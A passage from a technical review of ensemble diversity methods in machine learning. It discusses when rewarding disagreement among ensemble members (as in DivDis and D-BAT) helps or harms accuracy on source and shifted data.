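Rewarding diversity helped 78% of the small-network ensembles and harmed 61% of the large-network ones. The paper's main text gives the small-network figure as 73% of 86 ensembles. The effect also depended on how diversity was measured. Rewarding variance helped all 20 of the small-network ensembles that used it and harmed 25 of the 35 large-network ones. Rewarding each member's divergence from the others helped only 10 of 23 small-network ensembles and harmed 11.

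On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 members trained normally had a combined accuracy of 71.5%. A moderate reward for the Jensen gap lowered it to 71.1%, and a strong reward (β = 0.9) lowered it to 70.2%, a loss of 1.3 points. Jeffares and colleagues measured a loss of 5.4 points with ResNet-18 at β = 1. The two groups used different numbers of members and different training settings, but the figures are consistent with most of the accuracy loss occurring close to joint training.

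Combining different architectures can also produce diversity, without any penalty. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from networks already trained separately. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those with mixed architectures did slightly better. Using stronger members helped far more, even though they disagreed less. The same pattern appeared on shifted images, including corrupted ImageNet photographs.

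### Why confident, correct members leave little room

Abe and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to how often members are both confident and correct. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so when one member becomes less confident in the right answer, the others may be unable to become more confident.

Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 60%. If they move to 90% and 30%, their average doesn't change, so the combined loss stays at 0.51 while the Jensen gap rises from 0 to 0.14. But if both start at 99% and one falls to 50%, the average is at most 75%, even if the other reaches 100%, and the combined loss rises from 0.01 to at least 0.29. Any substantial disagreement therefore increases the combined loss on inputs where both members are already confident in the correct class.

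Large networks produce many predictions of this kind. A ResNet-50 ensemble was at least 90% confident on about 55% of ImageNet's validation images, and about 95% of those predictions were correct. A diversity reward could avoid affecting these images only if the wrong predictions were identified in advance. Abe and colleagues examined the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. This was true for both small and large networks, but small networks make more predictions that are uncertain or wrong, so there are more that diversity could improve.

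If this explanation is right, diversity should harm large networks less when their outputs have no upper limit. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. They also found that label smoothing, which trains classifiers to be less confident, reduced the harm but did not remove it, so overconfidence may be only part of the cause.

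### From labelled to unlabeled inputs

Both studies force diversity on labeled training data, where every ensemble member should give the same answer. DivDis and D-BAT force it on unlabeled inputs, and three differences limit how far the studies' results apply to these two methods.

DivDis and D-BAT prevent learner collusion on source data by adding up each member's own loss on the labels, as independent training does, so one member cannot offset another's errors. D-BAT also freezes its first model before training the second, so the two cannot shift together. On unlabeled inputs, heads that train together could still shift toward opposite labels without learning a new feature, but the label-balance term in DivDis discourages this.

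Second, conflict inputs reverse the argument about confidence. When a cow is on grass, members that use the background and members that use the animal are both right, so forcing them to disagree makes one of them wrong. Abe and colleagues' reasoning applies fully there, as does the earlier bound on accuracy under complete disagreement. When a cow is on sand, however, ordinary members may all be confidently wrong, and with two classes, any member that changes its prediction becomes right. An unlabeled set with many conflict inputs therefore allows useful disagreement that an ordinary training set does not.

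Even then, the combined prediction may gain much less than the best member. If one member classifies by the animal and another by the background, with equal confidence, their average is a tie on a photograph of a cow on sand. On such photographs, the best member improves from always wrong to always right, but the combined prediction improves only to chance.

The third difference is that neither study tests whether forced diversity improves an ensemble's best member on conflict inputs. Abe and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1 and found the same pattern as on the original test images, but nothing suggests that a shortcut in the training images fails on CIFAR-10.1. Their review of earlier work lists D-BAT and DivDis among the methods that beat ordinary ensembles by using additional data.

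The two studies therefore give good reason not to force members to disagree on labelled data when the goal is to improve an averaged ensemble of large networks. They provide much less evidence about searching for a second rule on underspecified data. Lee and colleagues say that the heads of their own method, DivDis, will not become diverse if only one function can achieve a low training loss. On such data there is no second rule to find, so strengthening a disagreement penalty can only make the members fit the labels less well.

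Later results fit this division. In 2026, Yunis tested diversity losses on language models to improve the combined prediction, and none clearly beat a random ensemble. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues compared methods on the original Waterbirds by scoring a single head. DivDis and ACE beat ordinary training, but D-BAT with a large diversity weight did not.

### The price on source-like data

Methods that use unlabeled inputs can still lose accuracy on data like the source data. In Pagliardini and colleagues' confidence test on CIFAR-10, D-BAT's combined accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2%, 0.8 points below an ordinary ensemble's. MC-dropout, which averages 20 predictions from one network with some of its neurons randomly switched off each time, scored 90.4%.

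A 0.8-point drop in accuracy means about 10% more errors. D-BAT's lower confidence on unfamiliar images may justify this loss in a system that can refer uncertain cases to a person, but not in one that will receive only images from familiar classes.

The unlabeled set probably kept the loss of accuracy small. It contained no images from the five training classes, so the networks could disagree on it without contradicting the source labels. A similar experiment with digits showed no visible loss. Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to tell zeros from ones and used the other digits, along with randomly cropped images, as the unlabeled set. All the ensembles reached about 99% accuracy, but only D-BAT gave uncertain predictions on artificial blends far from both digits.

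Other methods reduced accuracy more. SED lowered combined accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs by about two points, and the gradient penalty lowered the best member's accuracy on the digits in the collages by a few points.

These accuracy losses are hard to compare because they are based on different measures of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figure is for a combined prediction, and individual members may lose more accuracy than it shows. A developer who plans to keep one member needs that member's source accuracy, which the CIFAR-10 experiment does not provide.

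### When source and target accuracy rise together

In the DivDis tuning experiment on the original Waterbirds, settings with high source accuracy also tended to have high target accuracy, both on average and in the worst group. This seems to contradict the idea that forcing diversity lowers accuracy. Lee and colleagues saw a similar trend on CelebA.

DivDis depended less than JTT on group labels for tuning. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% when tuned for that measure and 81.0% when tuned for average accuracy, compared with 86.7% and 62.5% for JTT. On CelebA, the choice of tuning measure made no difference to DivDis, but it performed poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. JTT reached 81.1% when tuned for worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

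Source and target accuracy can rise together for two reasons. One is that the source data contain exceptions to the shortcut. If the background matches the bird in 95% of source photographs, a head that recognises birds with 98% accuracy beats a background head on both source and target data. But if the birds are hard to recognise and that head is only 92% accurate, the background head scores higher on source data. The intended rule is more accurate than the shortcut on source data only if its error rate is lower than the share of exceptions. Even then, a head that combines both features may score higher on source data than one that uses only the bird.

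The other reason is that an excessive penalty lowers the heads' accuracy on every kind of data. Settings with such penalties score badly on both source and target data, so including them in a grid creates a positive correlation even if source accuracy cannot distinguish between the better settings. The DivDis grid covered strong penalties but not ordinary training, where the weight is zero. Ordinary training can combine high source accuracy with low worst-group accuracy, so including it would have weakened the correlation.

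When the correlation is complete, the source data contain no exceptions to it. A developer can then use source accuracy to detect a head that the penalty has damaged, but not to tell which of the undamaged heads follows the intended rule. Source accuracy can therefore help set an upper limit on the diversity weight, but choosing a value below that limit requires labelled conflict inputs or a signal from the unlabelled set, such as ACE's combined loss.
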